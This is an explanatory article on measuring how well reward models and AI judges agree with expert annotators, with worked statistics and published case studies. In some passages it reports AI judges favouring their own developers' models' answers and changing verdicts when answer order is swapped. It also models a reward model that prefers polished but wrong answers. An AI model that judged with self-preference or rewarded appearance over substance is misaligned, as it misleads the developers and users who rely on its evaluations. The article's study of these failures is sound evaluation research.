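Claude Sonnet 5 scores 25 points higher against annotator C than against annotator B, but the ranking of the ten models changes much less. The rankings from any two annotators have a rank correlation between 0.83 and 0.98, and the same three models take the top three places each time. Some models in the middle move, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranks fourth against A and eighth against C.

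Differences between models vary less from annotator to annotator than the scores themselves, because a strict or unusual annotator tends to lower every model's score. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's average score is 67%, plus or minus 27 points, using the t distribution and counting only the error from the choice of annotators. Its lead over GPT-OSS-20B is 18 points, plus or minus about 3. Its lead over Claude Sonnet 5 is 3.5 points, plus or minus 5.6, so three annotators aren't enough to tell which model is better.

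Pochampally also compared each student with the other two, on the scenarios where those two agreed. The match rates ranged from 74% to 80%, each with a margin of about 8 points. Pochampally warns that this range isn't a ceiling, partly because each comparison uses a different set of scenarios. The margins come from resampling only the scenarios, so they exclude the error from having only three annotators.

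### Bias in the estimators

Even with a very large test, some methods of estimating a ceiling would be wrong on average. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, derive formulas for this bias in four common methods. They study models that predict brain recordings, scored by correlation. Their formulas don't apply directly to choices between two answers, but most of the conclusions have a counterpart:

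| Result for brain recordings | For choices between two answers |
|---|---|
| Comparing each person with the average of the others gives too low a ceiling | Holds |
| Including the person's own data gives too high a ceiling if people respond alike and have similar noise | Holds for an ordinary reward model, even if experts differ |
| Both methods give too low a ceiling in large groups if people respond differently | Holds only for models that adapt to each expert |
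| Methods that take a square root can read too high when the shared signal is weak | Holds for the inequality's upper limit |
| Noise shared between people raises every estimate | Holds |

The third result depends on the fact that neuroscientists usually fit a separate model to each person, so it can learn individual differences that a group average hides. A personalized reward model can also learn these differences, but an ordinary one can't because it gives everyone the same answer. For the two camps of psychiatrists in the earlier example, both methods approach 70% as the panel grows, while a personalized model could reach 100%.

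The square-root problem affects the upper limit (1 + √(2A − 1))/2, where A is expert–expert agreement. Suppose five experts judge 200 pairs by tossing coins, so the true ceiling is 50%. Measured agreement will typically be off by about one point. If it falls below 50%, the evaluator has to treat the root as zero, so low readings can't offset high ones. The estimated limit averages 53%, and for about one panel in six it is 57% or more. This bias is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes 16 times as many pairs.

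### Percentages of the ceiling

Evaluators sometimes report how much of the distance from guessing to the ceiling a model has covered. The calculation divides by the ceiling minus 50%, so when the ceiling is close to 50%, a small error in it changes the result enormously. In both rows below, the model is three points below the estimated ceiling, and the ceiling has a margin of error of four points:

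| Model | Ceiling | Model minus ceiling | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 80% (76% to 84%) | −3 points (−7 to +1) | 90% (79% to 104%) |
| 53% | 56% (52% to 60%) | −3 points (−7 to +1) | 50% (30% to 150%) |

If the margin were six points, the lowest plausible ceiling in the second row would be 50%, and the share would have no upper limit.

When only a lower estimate of the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend a range from the uncorrected score to the score divided by the lower estimate, capped at 100%. For the panel of five, chance-corrected agreement gives a range of 48% to 98%. This range covers uncertainty about how far the ceiling lies above the lower estimate, but not the error from sampling pairs and experts.

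The difference in percentage points between the model and the ceiling, recalculated in each resample, accounts for sampling error and avoids dividing by a number near zero. In the five-expert example, reporting that the model is "six points below the ceiling, plus or minus 17" makes it clear that the panel is too small to show whether the model has any room left to improve. An evaluator could also report that the model has covered 80% of the distance to the ceiling, but that figure alone doesn't show the uncertainty.

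## How do reward models and AI judges compare with experts in published studies?

Bao and colleagues ran the largest test so far of reward models against working scientists. They asked scientists who had recently posted preprints to judge research hypotheses that language models had written from the scientists' own papers. The 6,749 who took part worked in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Each received five hypotheses and rated them from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility (whether someone could design an experiment to test the idea) and the probability that the idea is true. Bao and colleagues converted each scientist's ratings into pairs, dropped the ties and kept 5,000 pairs for testing.

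They tested three leading public reward models and several AI judges, then trained their own reward models on the scientists' ratings:

| Model | Feasibility | Probability | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the best public reward model | 53% | 55% | 49% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, rating each idea separately | 41% | 55% | 43% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing two ideas directly | 59% | 61% | 61% |
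| Trained on biologists' ratings | 62% | 67% | 69% |
| Trained on social scientists' ratings | 62% | 67% | 64% |
| Trained on medical scientists' ratings | 60% | 66% | 67% |
| Trained on chemists' ratings | 48% | 62% | 60% |

The best public reward model did little better than guessing. When the AI judge rated ideas separately, it scored below 50% on feasibility and novelty, probably because it often gave both ideas the same rating and so picked no winner. Comparing the ideas directly raised its score on novelty by 18 points, but Bao and colleagues found that rewording the question changed such verdicts.

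The paper's headline range for the trained models, 62% to 69%, covers only biology and social science. According to the paper, chemistry and medicine had too little training data for separate models, and a single model trained on all four fields sometimes did better in those two fields.

### A yardstick from conference reviews

Only the paper's author rated each set of hypotheses, so the survey can't show how often two scientists would agree. Bao and colleagues instead used peer reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. For pairs of papers submitted to the same conference, they compared one reviewer's score for each paper, then checked whether the scores from a second reviewer of each paper favored the same one. The second pair of scores did so 61.0% of the time.

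The reviewers judged finished papers, while the surveyed scientists judged AI-written ideas. Comparing two papers also usually involves four reviewers, because each paper has its own first and second reviewer. A paper can therefore win because its reviewer was lenient. In the survey, one person rated both ideas, so leniency canceled out. If scores follow a bell curve and a fifth of their variation comes from how lenient each reviewer is, two people who each scored both papers would have agreed about 64% of the time instead of 61%. Bao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call 61% a floor.

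Other differences make even the direction of the error uncertain. The survey's comprehension test and its screening for careless answers could have made its ratings more consistent than conference reviews. But scientists rated ideas that resembled their own as less novel and more probable, so a second scientist without similar ideas might agree with the author less than 61% of the time. Most of the conferences were in computing, a field the survey largely avoided.

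Even if we accept 61% as the human baseline, not all the trained models beat it. The chemistry model falls short on feasibility and novelty, and the medical model falls short on feasibility. The off-the-shelf AI judge reaches 61% on two of the three qualities. A co-author's ratings of the same five hypotheses would be a much better human baseline.

### Experts and models on the same items

Studies that measure experts and models on the same items more often test AI judges than reward models. GDPval has one of the clearest comparisons. Its automated grader, built on GPT-5, chose between finished pieces of professional work. Patwardhan and colleagues scored experts and the grader with the same formula, which gives one point for the same verdict, half a point if only one judge declares a tie, and nothing for opposite verdicts. Two experts scored 70.8% against each other, and the grader scored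 65.7% against an expert. The label used to score each expert excluded that expert's own vote.

A coin toss would score 50% under this formula, so the grader had about three-quarters of a professional's advantage over guessing. The best possible model could do much better than both the grader and a professional. If ties were rare, the inequality from the section on ceilings would allow a score of up to 82%.

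The grader's agreement with experts also varied across models, which matters when using it to compare them. It agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's more capable models, and Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models favor their own answers. Both agreement rates were highest for weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. The experts' verdicts were also uncertain, since 23% of ratings favored GPT-5's work when other experts re-examined comparisons it had lost.

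The published error margins come from resampling the grades for each piece of work. They leave out the error from having only 220 tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of those tasks because the grader couldn't handle them reliably. The grader dates from 2025, so newer models may agree with professionals more often.

HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 as its AI judge to decide whether a chatbot's answer meets a physician's criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a macro F1 score of 0.709 for this judge. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for passes and one for failures. The F1 score for passes combines the share of the judge's passes that physicians also passed with the share of physicians' passes that the judge also passed. A judge that passed every answer would match physicians on about 77% of verdicts but have a macro F1 of only 0.44.

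If we treat every case as having two physicians, we can estimate from their 22.5% disagreement rate and 77% pass rate that their macro F1 against each other is about 0.68. GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas describe the result the same way, citing a range of 55% to 75% for both kinds of agreement.

A study by Bedi and colleagues reports an intraclass correlation of 0.47 for a jury of language models and 0.43 between clinicians. That comparison may favor the models, because combining several judges' ratings reduces the scatter in individual ratings. Combining the ratings of several clinicians would have the same effect.

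### Whose votes make up the reference label

In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan. Two physicians independently judged whether chatbot answers met the criteria, and they agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts. The research team, led by its physicians, then settled the disagreements to produce labels for checking AI graders.

If the settled labels kept every verdict on which the two physicians agreed, each physician would match them 87.8% of the time on average, which is the 75.6% they agreed on plus half of the rest. The extra 12 points come from counting the physicians' own votes in the labels. The same problem inflated the human figure in TASTE. A fairer test would score the AI grader against one physician at a time and compare the result with 75.6%.

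A judge's score also depends on which group of people supplied the labels. On MultiPref, Jha compared three open-weight language models with the experts' majority label and with the crowd workers':

| AI judge | Match with experts | Match with crowd workers | Verdict reversed when the answers swapped places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 24.5% |
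| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 23.7% |

All three judges matched the crowd workers more often than the experts, by about four to seven percentage points. Jha suggests that developers may have trained the models on crowd workers' preferences, but couldn't test this without knowing the training data. The match rates cover only pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both presentation orders. When Jha included the other pairs, the gap shrank to between two and four points.

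These scores aren't directly comparable with the 49.9% rate at which two experts gave the same label. That rate includes pairs that the judges' scores leave out, and it compares one expert with another, while the judges were compared with a label made from both experts' votes. The experts disagreed on half the pairs, so a fixed rule had to set the label for those. If every disagreement counts as a tie, a judge that never declares ties can't score above 49.9%.

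Omar and colleagues' replacement test gives a fairer comparison for MultiPref. Replacing a human annotator with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.28 to 0.33. This implies an alpha of about 0.35 between the model and a person, so the model agreed with people more than a typical annotator did. However, the human labels didn't have to come from experts.

Jha also found that the output format alone could change a judge's verdicts. When one judge returned a bare label instead of a structured record, its verdict stayed the same on only 47.2% of 500 pairs. A published match rate therefore applies to a particular model, prompt and format.

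Disagreements about individual pairs can cancel out when developers use the labels only to rank chatbots. In MultiPref, crowd workers and experts ranked the six chatbots in the same order. But Jha estimates that switching groups would change the position of at least one chatbot in a ranking of ten 86% of the time. Disagreements affect reward models more because these models learn from individual choices.

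### A bar that weak judges can clear

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) shows that matching human agreement can mean little. The study tests whether later astronomy papers took up research questions generated from earlier papers. Annotators read abstracts of the later papers and decided whether each question had been answered, partly addressed, raised again but left open, or not addressed.

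Two human annotators labeled 90 questions independently. One was a non-expert who had written the submission under test, and the other was a hired professional team. Mao compared them with five language models:

| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Non-expert and professional team | 0.17 |
| Professional team and each model | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Non-expert and each model | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |

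Every model agreed with the professional team at least as well as the non-expert did. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo each chose the label "answered" at most four times in 90. GPT-4.1 had the highest kappa with the team but made basic errors. When Mao paired each question with papers retrieved for a different one, GPT-4.1 still rated the papers as engaging with the question in 20% of cases.

The human kappa of 0.17 is an uncertain baseline. With 90 questions, its margin of error is about 0.15, so it could be close to zero or above 0.30. It also doesn't measure agreement between experts, because one of the two annotators wasn't an expert.

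The two frontier models gave the same label to 67 of the 90 questions, a kappa of 0.60, but neither model's kappa with the professional team was above 0.21. Agreement between models can therefore be misleading evidence of reliability. Mao blames the four labels rather than the judges, and recommends measuring agreement between people before scoring any judge against their labels. That would catch the problem early, but any minimum kappa set for people should allow for legitimate differences in taste, which clearer labels can't remove.

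### How human agreement became a target

Developers first used these agreement rates to check their labelers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons between summaries. On comparisons that enough labelers had judged, taking the majority vote of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, so the human figure already depended on whether it described one person or a vote.

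Ouyang and colleagues reported similar checks for InstructGPT in 2022. The labelers who supplied its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group that hadn't taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. A panel with higher agreement therefore isn't necessarily better qualified. Neither project used its agreement rate to show that a model could replace experts.

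Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, used the level of agreement between humans as a target for AI judges. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Its 58 human labelers were mostly graduate students, whom the researchers counted as experts. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, which was over 80% of the time.

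| Answers compared | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| First question, ties dropped | 85% | 81% |
| First question, ties counted | 66% | 63% |
| Follow-up, ties dropped | 85% | 82% |
| Follow-up, ties counted | 66% | 67% |

Zheng and colleagues compared two different individuals, so nobody was scored against their own vote. But dropping ties gave GPT-4 an advantage over people. The researchers counted a GPT-4 verdict as a tie if it changed when the two answers swapped places, so the 85% leaves out many of its least reliable verdicts. The four-point lead on the first question has a margin of error of about four points, even if every vote is treated as independent.

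*Rating Roulette* (2025) reports nearly the opposite result on the same benchmark, with 82.7% agreement between people and only 67.1% between GPT-4 and people. These figures may not be comparable, because the first is close to Zheng and colleagues' rate without ties and the second is close to their rate with ties. The gap is much smaller in Krippendorff's alpha (0.48 between people and 0.40 for GPT-4), which supports this suspicion. Accuracy and alpha together imply a chance agreement of 67% for people and 46% for GPT-4, which would be surprising if both figures used the same labels.

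Methods have improved since then. *HREF* (2024) scored AI judges by their average leave-one-out agreement with four annotators, though these were screened crowd workers rather than experts. The tests by Calderon, Omar and their colleagues added explicit limits on how much worse than a person a model may perform. GDPval used professionals with at least four years' experience in the relevant occupation instead of graduate students.

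The tasks have also become harder, so a human baseline from 2023 is a poor guide to expert work today. With ties dropped, GPT-4 agreed with MT-Bench's labelers three or four percentage points more often than the labelers agreed with each other. On GDPval, a grader built on the much stronger GPT-5 fell five points short of the agreement rate among professionals.

In the table below, "own vote excluded" means that the human figure either compares different people or uses a label that leaves out the vote of the person being scored.

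| Study | Human panel | Reference label | Human figure | Model figure | Same items? | Own vote excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | 6,749 scientists, one per set of ideas | That scientist's preference | 61.0%, from conference reviewers | 49% to 55% for the best public reward model; 62% to 69% for the biology and social science models | No | Yes |
| Patwardhan and colleagues (GDPval) | Professionals in 44 occupations | One professional's verdict | 70.8% | 65.7% | Yes | Yes |
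| Borgohain and Mariathas (HealthBench) | 186 physicians, usually two per case | Physicians' verdicts | Macro F1 of about 0.68 (calculated) | Macro F1 of 0.709 | Yes | Yes |
| Jha (MultiPref) | Two experts per pair | One expert for people; both experts' combined label for models | 49.9% | 43% to 47% | No | Yes |
| Mao | One non-expert and one professional team | The team's label | Kappa of 0.17 | Kappa of 0.17 to 0.26 | Yes | Yes |
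| Zheng and colleagues (MT-Bench, first question, no ties) | 58 labelers, mostly graduate students | One labeler's vote | 81% | 85% | Only partly | Yes |
| Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | About 40 contractors | Training labelers' choices | 72.6% | 72.4% | Unclear | Yes |

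## When a model agrees with experts better than experts do, is it better than they are?

In the earlier example, 80% of experts prefer the same answer on each pair. A model that always picks the popular answer agrees with an expert 80% of the time, while two experts agree only 68% of the time. The model can do this without special insight because it has no individual quirks. A reward model trained on many people's choices can gain the same advantage, because their quirks tend to cancel out in training.

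If the majority answer is always correct, this model is right on every pair while an expert is right on only 80%, even though polling the experts would give the same answers as the model. But if experts tend to make the same mistakes, a model can agree with them more often than they agree with each other and still be a worse judge than they are.

### Formulas that outperformed the psychologists they copied

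The psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 comparisons between professionals' predictions and simple formulas, and the formulas usually did at least as well. Those formulas used data on actual outcomes. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether a formula could beat professionals after learning only from their own judgments, which is closer to how a reward model learns.

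Goldberg used data that Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed each patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only the patients' scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, and rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 questionnaire scores that best reproduced that person's ratings. The diagnoses played no part in choosing the weights. The table shows how strongly the ratings and the formulas correlated with the diagnoses:

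| | Psychologists' ratings | Formula fitted to those ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Average rating of all 29 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist each imitated. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

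Goldberg's equations divide the difference between the formula and the psychologist into a gain and a loss. For a typical psychologist, the formula gained about 0.07 because it applied the same weights to every patient, while a psychologist's attention varies. It lost about 0.05 because a weighted sum can't capture valid judgments about how the scores interact. Averaging 29 people's ratings had already removed most of the inconsistency, so a formula fitted to the average gained only 0.04 and still lost 0.05.

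The average rating (0.35) was also more accurate than the typical formula (0.31). A model that outperforms individual experts may therefore still be less accurate than the whole panel.

Consistency may be only part of the explanation. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reports that even linear formulas with random weights outperformed real judges, as long as each score counted in the right direction. In a graduate admissions example from *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, an equal weighting of test scores, grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college correlated 0.48 with later faculty ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgments. Adding up relevant information may work well even when the weights don't come from an expert, so a model that beats experts hasn't necessarily learned their skill.

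Copying also preserves mistakes the judges share. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser, who warned that if judges misunderstand some piece of information in the same way, a formula fitted to their decisions will also give it the wrong weight.

### When the model and the experts share a bias

Suppose one answer in each pair is better, and the pairs come in two kinds. On 80% of them, the ordinary pairs, each expert picks the better answer with probability 0.85. On the other 20%, the worse answer looks better, perhaps because it is longer and worded more confidently, and each expert picks the better answer with probability 0.3. Within each kind, the experts' errors are independent.

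Two experts agree on 74.5% of the ordinary pairs (0.85² + 0.15²) and 58% of the deceptive ones (0.3² + 0.7²). Over the whole test, expert–expert agreement is

0.8 × 0.745 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.712

Now take a reward model that is right on 90% of the ordinary pairs and always falls for appearances on the deceptive ones. It agrees with an expert on 78% of the ordinary pairs (0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15) and 70% of the deceptive ones, which gives

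0.8 × 0.78 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.764

The model agrees with experts about five points more often than they agree with each other, but it is less accurate than they are:

| Judge | Accuracy | Match with one expert | Match with the majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert | 74% | 71.2% | 79% |
| The reward model | 72% | 76.4% | 87% |
| A model that always picks the popular answer | 80% | 82% | 95% |
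| A perfect model | 100% | 74% | 81% |

The perfect model agrees with an expert only 74% of the time, because it agrees only when the expert is right. An evaluator who chose between models by their agreement with experts would choose the reward model over it. The single-expert ceiling here is 82%, and a model can reach it only by being wrong on every deceptive pair.

A bigger panel doesn't help much. A majority vote of five experts is right on 81% of pairs and a vote of seven on almost 82%, but accuracy falls toward 80% as the panel grows further, because the majority becomes more likely to choose the wrong answer on deceptive pairs.

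An evaluator could not detect this problem by analyzing the votes. A second test could have the same votes and model choices, but with the more impressive answer actually being better on the 20% of pairs where experts favor it. The experts would then be 82% accurate and the model 92%, so the model would lead by ten points instead of trailing by two, with the same agreement figures. To tell the two cases apart, the evaluator must know or assume which answers are correct.

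### A certificate based on agreement alone

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, propose such an assumption. Their method uses only people's labels and the model's, and aims to prove that the model is more accurate than the average person who labeled the data. It puts an upper bound on people's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's:

people's average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between people)

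model's accuracy ≥ model's match with the people's combined label

If the model's match rate is higher than the square root, the model is more accurate than the average person, as long as two assumptions hold.

The upper bound assumes that when one person is right about an item, a second person is at least as likely as usual to be right about it too. This is plausible because some items are easier than others. Under this assumption, the probability that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. Two people who are both right must agree, so their agreement rate is also at least that product. Averaging over all pairs shows that the square of their average accuracy can't exceed their average agreement, and taking the square root gives the bound.

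The strict form of the average includes each person's agreement with themselves, which is always 100%, so it noticeably raises the bound for a small panel. Xu and colleagues also use a lower version that leaves out these self-comparisons. They show that the two versions converge as the panel grows, but the lower one is only an approximation for a panel of three or five.

The lower bound on the model's accuracy rests on a stronger assumption. Xu and colleagues assume that where the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to be right than to give any particular wrong answer. Among those items, the model is then right at least as often as it gives the same wrong answer as the label. The model agrees with the label when both are right or both give the same wrong answer, so its accuracy is at least as high as its rate of agreement with the label.

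With only two answers, a model that doesn't correct the majority's mistake must repeat it. The relationship is then exact:

accuracy = match + e × (2c − 1)

Here e is the share of pairs the majority gets wrong, and c is the model's accuracy on those pairs. The lower bound holds only if c is at least one-half. With more than two answers, a model can satisfy the assumption with a lower c, because its errors can fall on several wrong answers.

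An example from Resnick and colleagues shows how much a classifier's accuracy can depend on c. If 90% of the labels are correct, a perfect classifier matches 90% of them. A classifier that is only 80% accurate also matches 90% if it repeats every error in the labels and adds as many of its own. With e at 0.1, the formula gives an accuracy of 100% when c is 1 and 80% when c is 0. Some methods correct for label errors by assuming that the classifier's errors are unrelated to people's, but Resnick and colleagues consider that assumption unsafe.

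In the shared-bias example, the majority of five experts is wrong on about 19% of pairs, and the reward model is right on only 10% of those. The formula subtracts 15 points from the model's 87% agreement with the majority, giving an accuracy of 72%. The certificate would omit this correction and treat 87% as a lower bound on the model's accuracy. The model would therefore pass the looser upper bound on the experts' accuracy, 84.4%, but narrowly fail the strict one, 87.7%. With seven experts, it would match the majority on 88.7% of pairs and pass both, since the strict bound would be 86.8%. The method would then certify a model that is two points less accurate than the average expert.

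### How well the assumptions held up

Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on two tasks with known answers. Ten crowd workers looked at 100 computer-generated images, each containing 20 to 40 objects, and picked the most common color out of three or the most common shape out of five. The researchers trained two image-recognition models for each task, a weak one on 128 images and a strong one on 512. The bounds behaved as the theory predicts, with the models' match rates staying below their true accuracy and the upper bounds staying above the workers' true accuracy.

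The assumption behind the upper bound held by a small margin. On colors, workers were 83.6% accurate overall and 85.0% accurate on images that another worker got right. On shapes, the figures were 54.2% and 58.6%.

When the workers' combined label was wrong, both color models were always right. The strong shape model was right 89.5% of the time and the weak one 57.9%. Those percentages correspond to 17 and 11 out of 19 images, and 11 out of 19 is little evidence that a model is right more than half the time.

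The tasks also suited the method. People miscount crowded shapes because counting is tedious, and there is no reason to expect the same errors from a program that detects and counts objects. The models apparently learned from the known contents of generated images, not from people's answers. A reward model learns from people's choices, so it is much more likely to repeat their mistakes.

Xu and colleagues then applied the certificate to published results on film-review sentences, which people had labeled by sentiment, and on the kind of sentence-pair task that Elangovan and colleagues used. The upper bounds below are the looser and strict versions:

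| Task | People per item | Upper bounds on people's accuracy | Best model's match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels | 3 | 93.9% and 96.0% | 97.1% |
| Film reviews, five labels | 3 | 66.0% and 79.0% | 59.1% |
| Sentence pairs, three labels | 5 | 87.9% and 90.4% | 91.9% |

Xu and colleagues also calculated how confident one could be that each result wasn't due to the sample of items. Using the looser upper bound, confidence for the best models was 62% on the two-label film reviews and 99.99% on the sentence pairs. With the strict bound, the same calculation gives about 70% for the sentence pairs. None of these figures accounts for uncertainty about the assumption that the models corrected people's errors more often than they repeated them. These tasks had no independent answers to check that assumption against, and Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of correct answers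 where possible.

When experts often disagree, the certificate is nearly impossible to earn. Agreement in TASTE's designer panel was 0.576, so the looser threshold, which is the square root of agreement, is 75.9%. The best possible model would match the majority of five designers on an estimated 75.6% of pairs, so even that model would be expected to fall just short. That estimate is uncertain, but the strict threshold of 81.3% is above every ceiling compatible with the designers' votes. With two possible answers, agreement in a large panel is at least 50%, so the looser threshold can't fall below about 71% even if the experts choose at random.

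For pairs, the earlier inequality gives a tighter upper bound. The experts' average accuracy equals a perfect model's score against one expert, so it can't exceed the single-expert ceiling:

experts' average accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

This lowers the threshold for the designers from 75.9% to 69.5%, which a very good model could reach. But it doesn't change the lower bound, and a model that shares the experts' biases would earn the certificate even more easily.

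### Evidence that would show a model is better

The most direct evidence comes from scoring the model and each expert on pairs whose correct answers are known independently of the panel. These pairs have to resemble the rest of the test. Suppose an evaluator in the shared-bias example could verify only the ordinary pairs, because errors in the deceptive ones are harder to detect. The model would score 90% and the experts 85%, even though the experts are more accurate over the whole test.

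If correct answers are expensive, an evaluator can concentrate on the pairs where the model and the panel's majority differ. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those pairs don't affect which is more accurate. The difference in accuracy is

share of pairs in dispute × (2w − 1)

where w is the share of disputed pairs on which the model is right. The model beats the majority only if w is above one-half. If the true value is 60%, it takes about 200 disputed pairs to have a good chance of showing that it isn't 50%.

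Adjudicators then have to decide who was right. They shouldn't know which answer the model chose or how the panel voted, and the evaluator should mix in some undisputed pairs so that the adjudicators can't assume every case is disputed. The undisputed pairs also give an estimate of how often the model and the majority are both wrong, which in the example is 17% of all pairs.

Blinding doesn't remove a shared bias, however. The next table shows what would happen if the adjudicator were simply another expert from the same profession:

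| | Reward model | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in dispute with the majority of five | 13% | 19% |
| Disputed pairs on which the model is right | 15% | 100% |
| Disputed pairs on which a new expert would side with it | 39% | 36% |

The new expert would side with the perfect model slightly less often than with the biased one, because most of the pairs on which the perfect model differs from the majority are deceptive. Adjudicators therefore need some advantage over the original panel, such as reference works or tools for checking calculations. An evaluator can test whether the advantage is large enough by including some disputed pairs with known answers.

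Another approach is to build pairs that separate appearance from quality. The evaluator starts with a correct answer, introduces a serious error into a copy, and writes a plain and a polished version of each. The two critical pairings are the polished correct answer against the plain incorrect one, and the plain correct answer against the polished incorrect one. A judge who looks only at substance will do equally well on both. The reward model in the example would do well on the first and score zero on the second, where the experts would score 30%.

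Such pairs can reveal a bias, but its practical effect depends on how common deceptive pairs are among real questions. When deceptive pairs make up 20% of the test, the experts are more accurate than the model. At 5%, the model would be more accurate, at 85.5% to the experts' 82.3%. The two are equally accurate when one pair in seven is deceptive. An evaluator who finds that a model scores polished errors too highly still has to estimate how often users will receive them.

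### A comparison with known answers

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results from a test that scores doctors and an AI system against known diagnoses instead of against each other. The system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and settle on a diagnosis. The test includes 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

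| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult, with textbooks and online references for physicians | 83% | 36% |
| Difficult, without references for physicians | | 22% |
| Emergency | 80% | 47% |

A bias the system shares with physicians can't inflate its score here. If most physicians would make a certain mistake, the system gets no credit for making it too. It gains a point for avoiding the mistake, whereas it would lose one in a test of agreement with physicians.

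*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version of the test worked. Each case began with a two- or three-sentence summary. A language model with access to the full case file answered questions and released test results only on request. If a physician or AI system ordered a test that the published case didn't mention, this model invented a plausible result, because answering "not available" would have hinted that the test was irrelevant.

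Even with a known diagnosis, someone has to decide whether a differently worded answer means the same thing. Nori and colleagues used another language model to grade the answers on a five-point scale written by physicians. A diagnosis counted as correct if it scored at least 4, meaning that the patient's treatment would be largely unchanged. Physicians then graded 56 of the AI system's diagnoses and 56 of the human ones. Cohen's kappa between the physicians and the AI grader was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the human ones. The physicians and the grader disagreed on only five of the 112, and in four of those the physicians thought the grader had been too strict. So few grading errors couldn't account for a gap of 47 points.

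The large gap shows that MAI-DxO was better than these physicians at solving these cases under the test conditions. Those conditions mattered, since access to references raised the physicians' score by 14 points. As IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out, the comparison left out the specialists or multidisciplinary teams who normally handle such difficult cases. The gap was 33 points on the emergency cases, which are closer to everyday practice. The simulations don't show whether patients would have fared better. According to EconoTimes, Microsoft plans a hospital study in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' assessments.

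The answers to published cases may also be in a model's training data. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 newest cases during development, partly because many of them had appeared after the models' training data ended. Evaluators who score a reward model against known answers should likewise prefer recent or unpublished cases.

MAI-DxO produces diagnoses, while a reward model chooses between answers, so MAI-DxO's result doesn't carry over directly. But an evaluator could use the same cases to test a reward model by showing it the findings from a case and two candidate diagnoses, the published one and a plausible wrong one that a physician had given. Physicians who had never seen the case would choose between the same two diagnoses. Because at least one physician had already made each mistake, the test would include many pairs on which experts and reward models might share a bias.

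### What "better" can mean when no answer is correct

There may be no correct answer when experts judge a poster design or a letter of condolence. If a judge's value is its expected agreement with a randomly drawn expert, as Resnick and colleagues propose, then a model that agrees with experts more than they agree with each other is better by definition. Averaging out personal quirks is then a real improvement, and rater equivalence expresses the size of that improvement as a number of experts.

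This kind of superiority is useful to a developer who wants answers that most professionals would approve of. It may be of little use to a client who chose a particular designer for an unusual style. It can also disadvantage a minority. In the earlier example of two camps of psychiatrists, a model that always sides with the larger camp scores 70% against the experts' 58%, yet never agrees with the smaller camp.

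The average can also hide unfairness to the people being judged. Resnick and colleagues give the example of a grading system that outperforms a panel of three people overall but does worse on assignments from one sex. An evaluator who cares about such differences has to compare the model with experts separately for each group.

Some would say the better judge is the one whose choices experts would endorse after more thought. An evaluator can test this on pairs where the model and the panel chose differently, by giving experts the reasons for both choices and asking them to decide again some days later, without revealing which choice was the model's. If they move toward the model's choice more often than toward the panel's, their first choices were probably hasty. The reasons need to be equally well written, or the test will measure how persuasive the writing is.

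Developers can also judge the model by the results of using it. They could have the model and an expert each pick the best of several designs for the same brief, then ask clients which of the two they would rather use, without telling them which one the model picked. If clients usually prefer the model's picks, the model is better than the expert at choosing designs for those clients, even if experts consider their own picks better designed.
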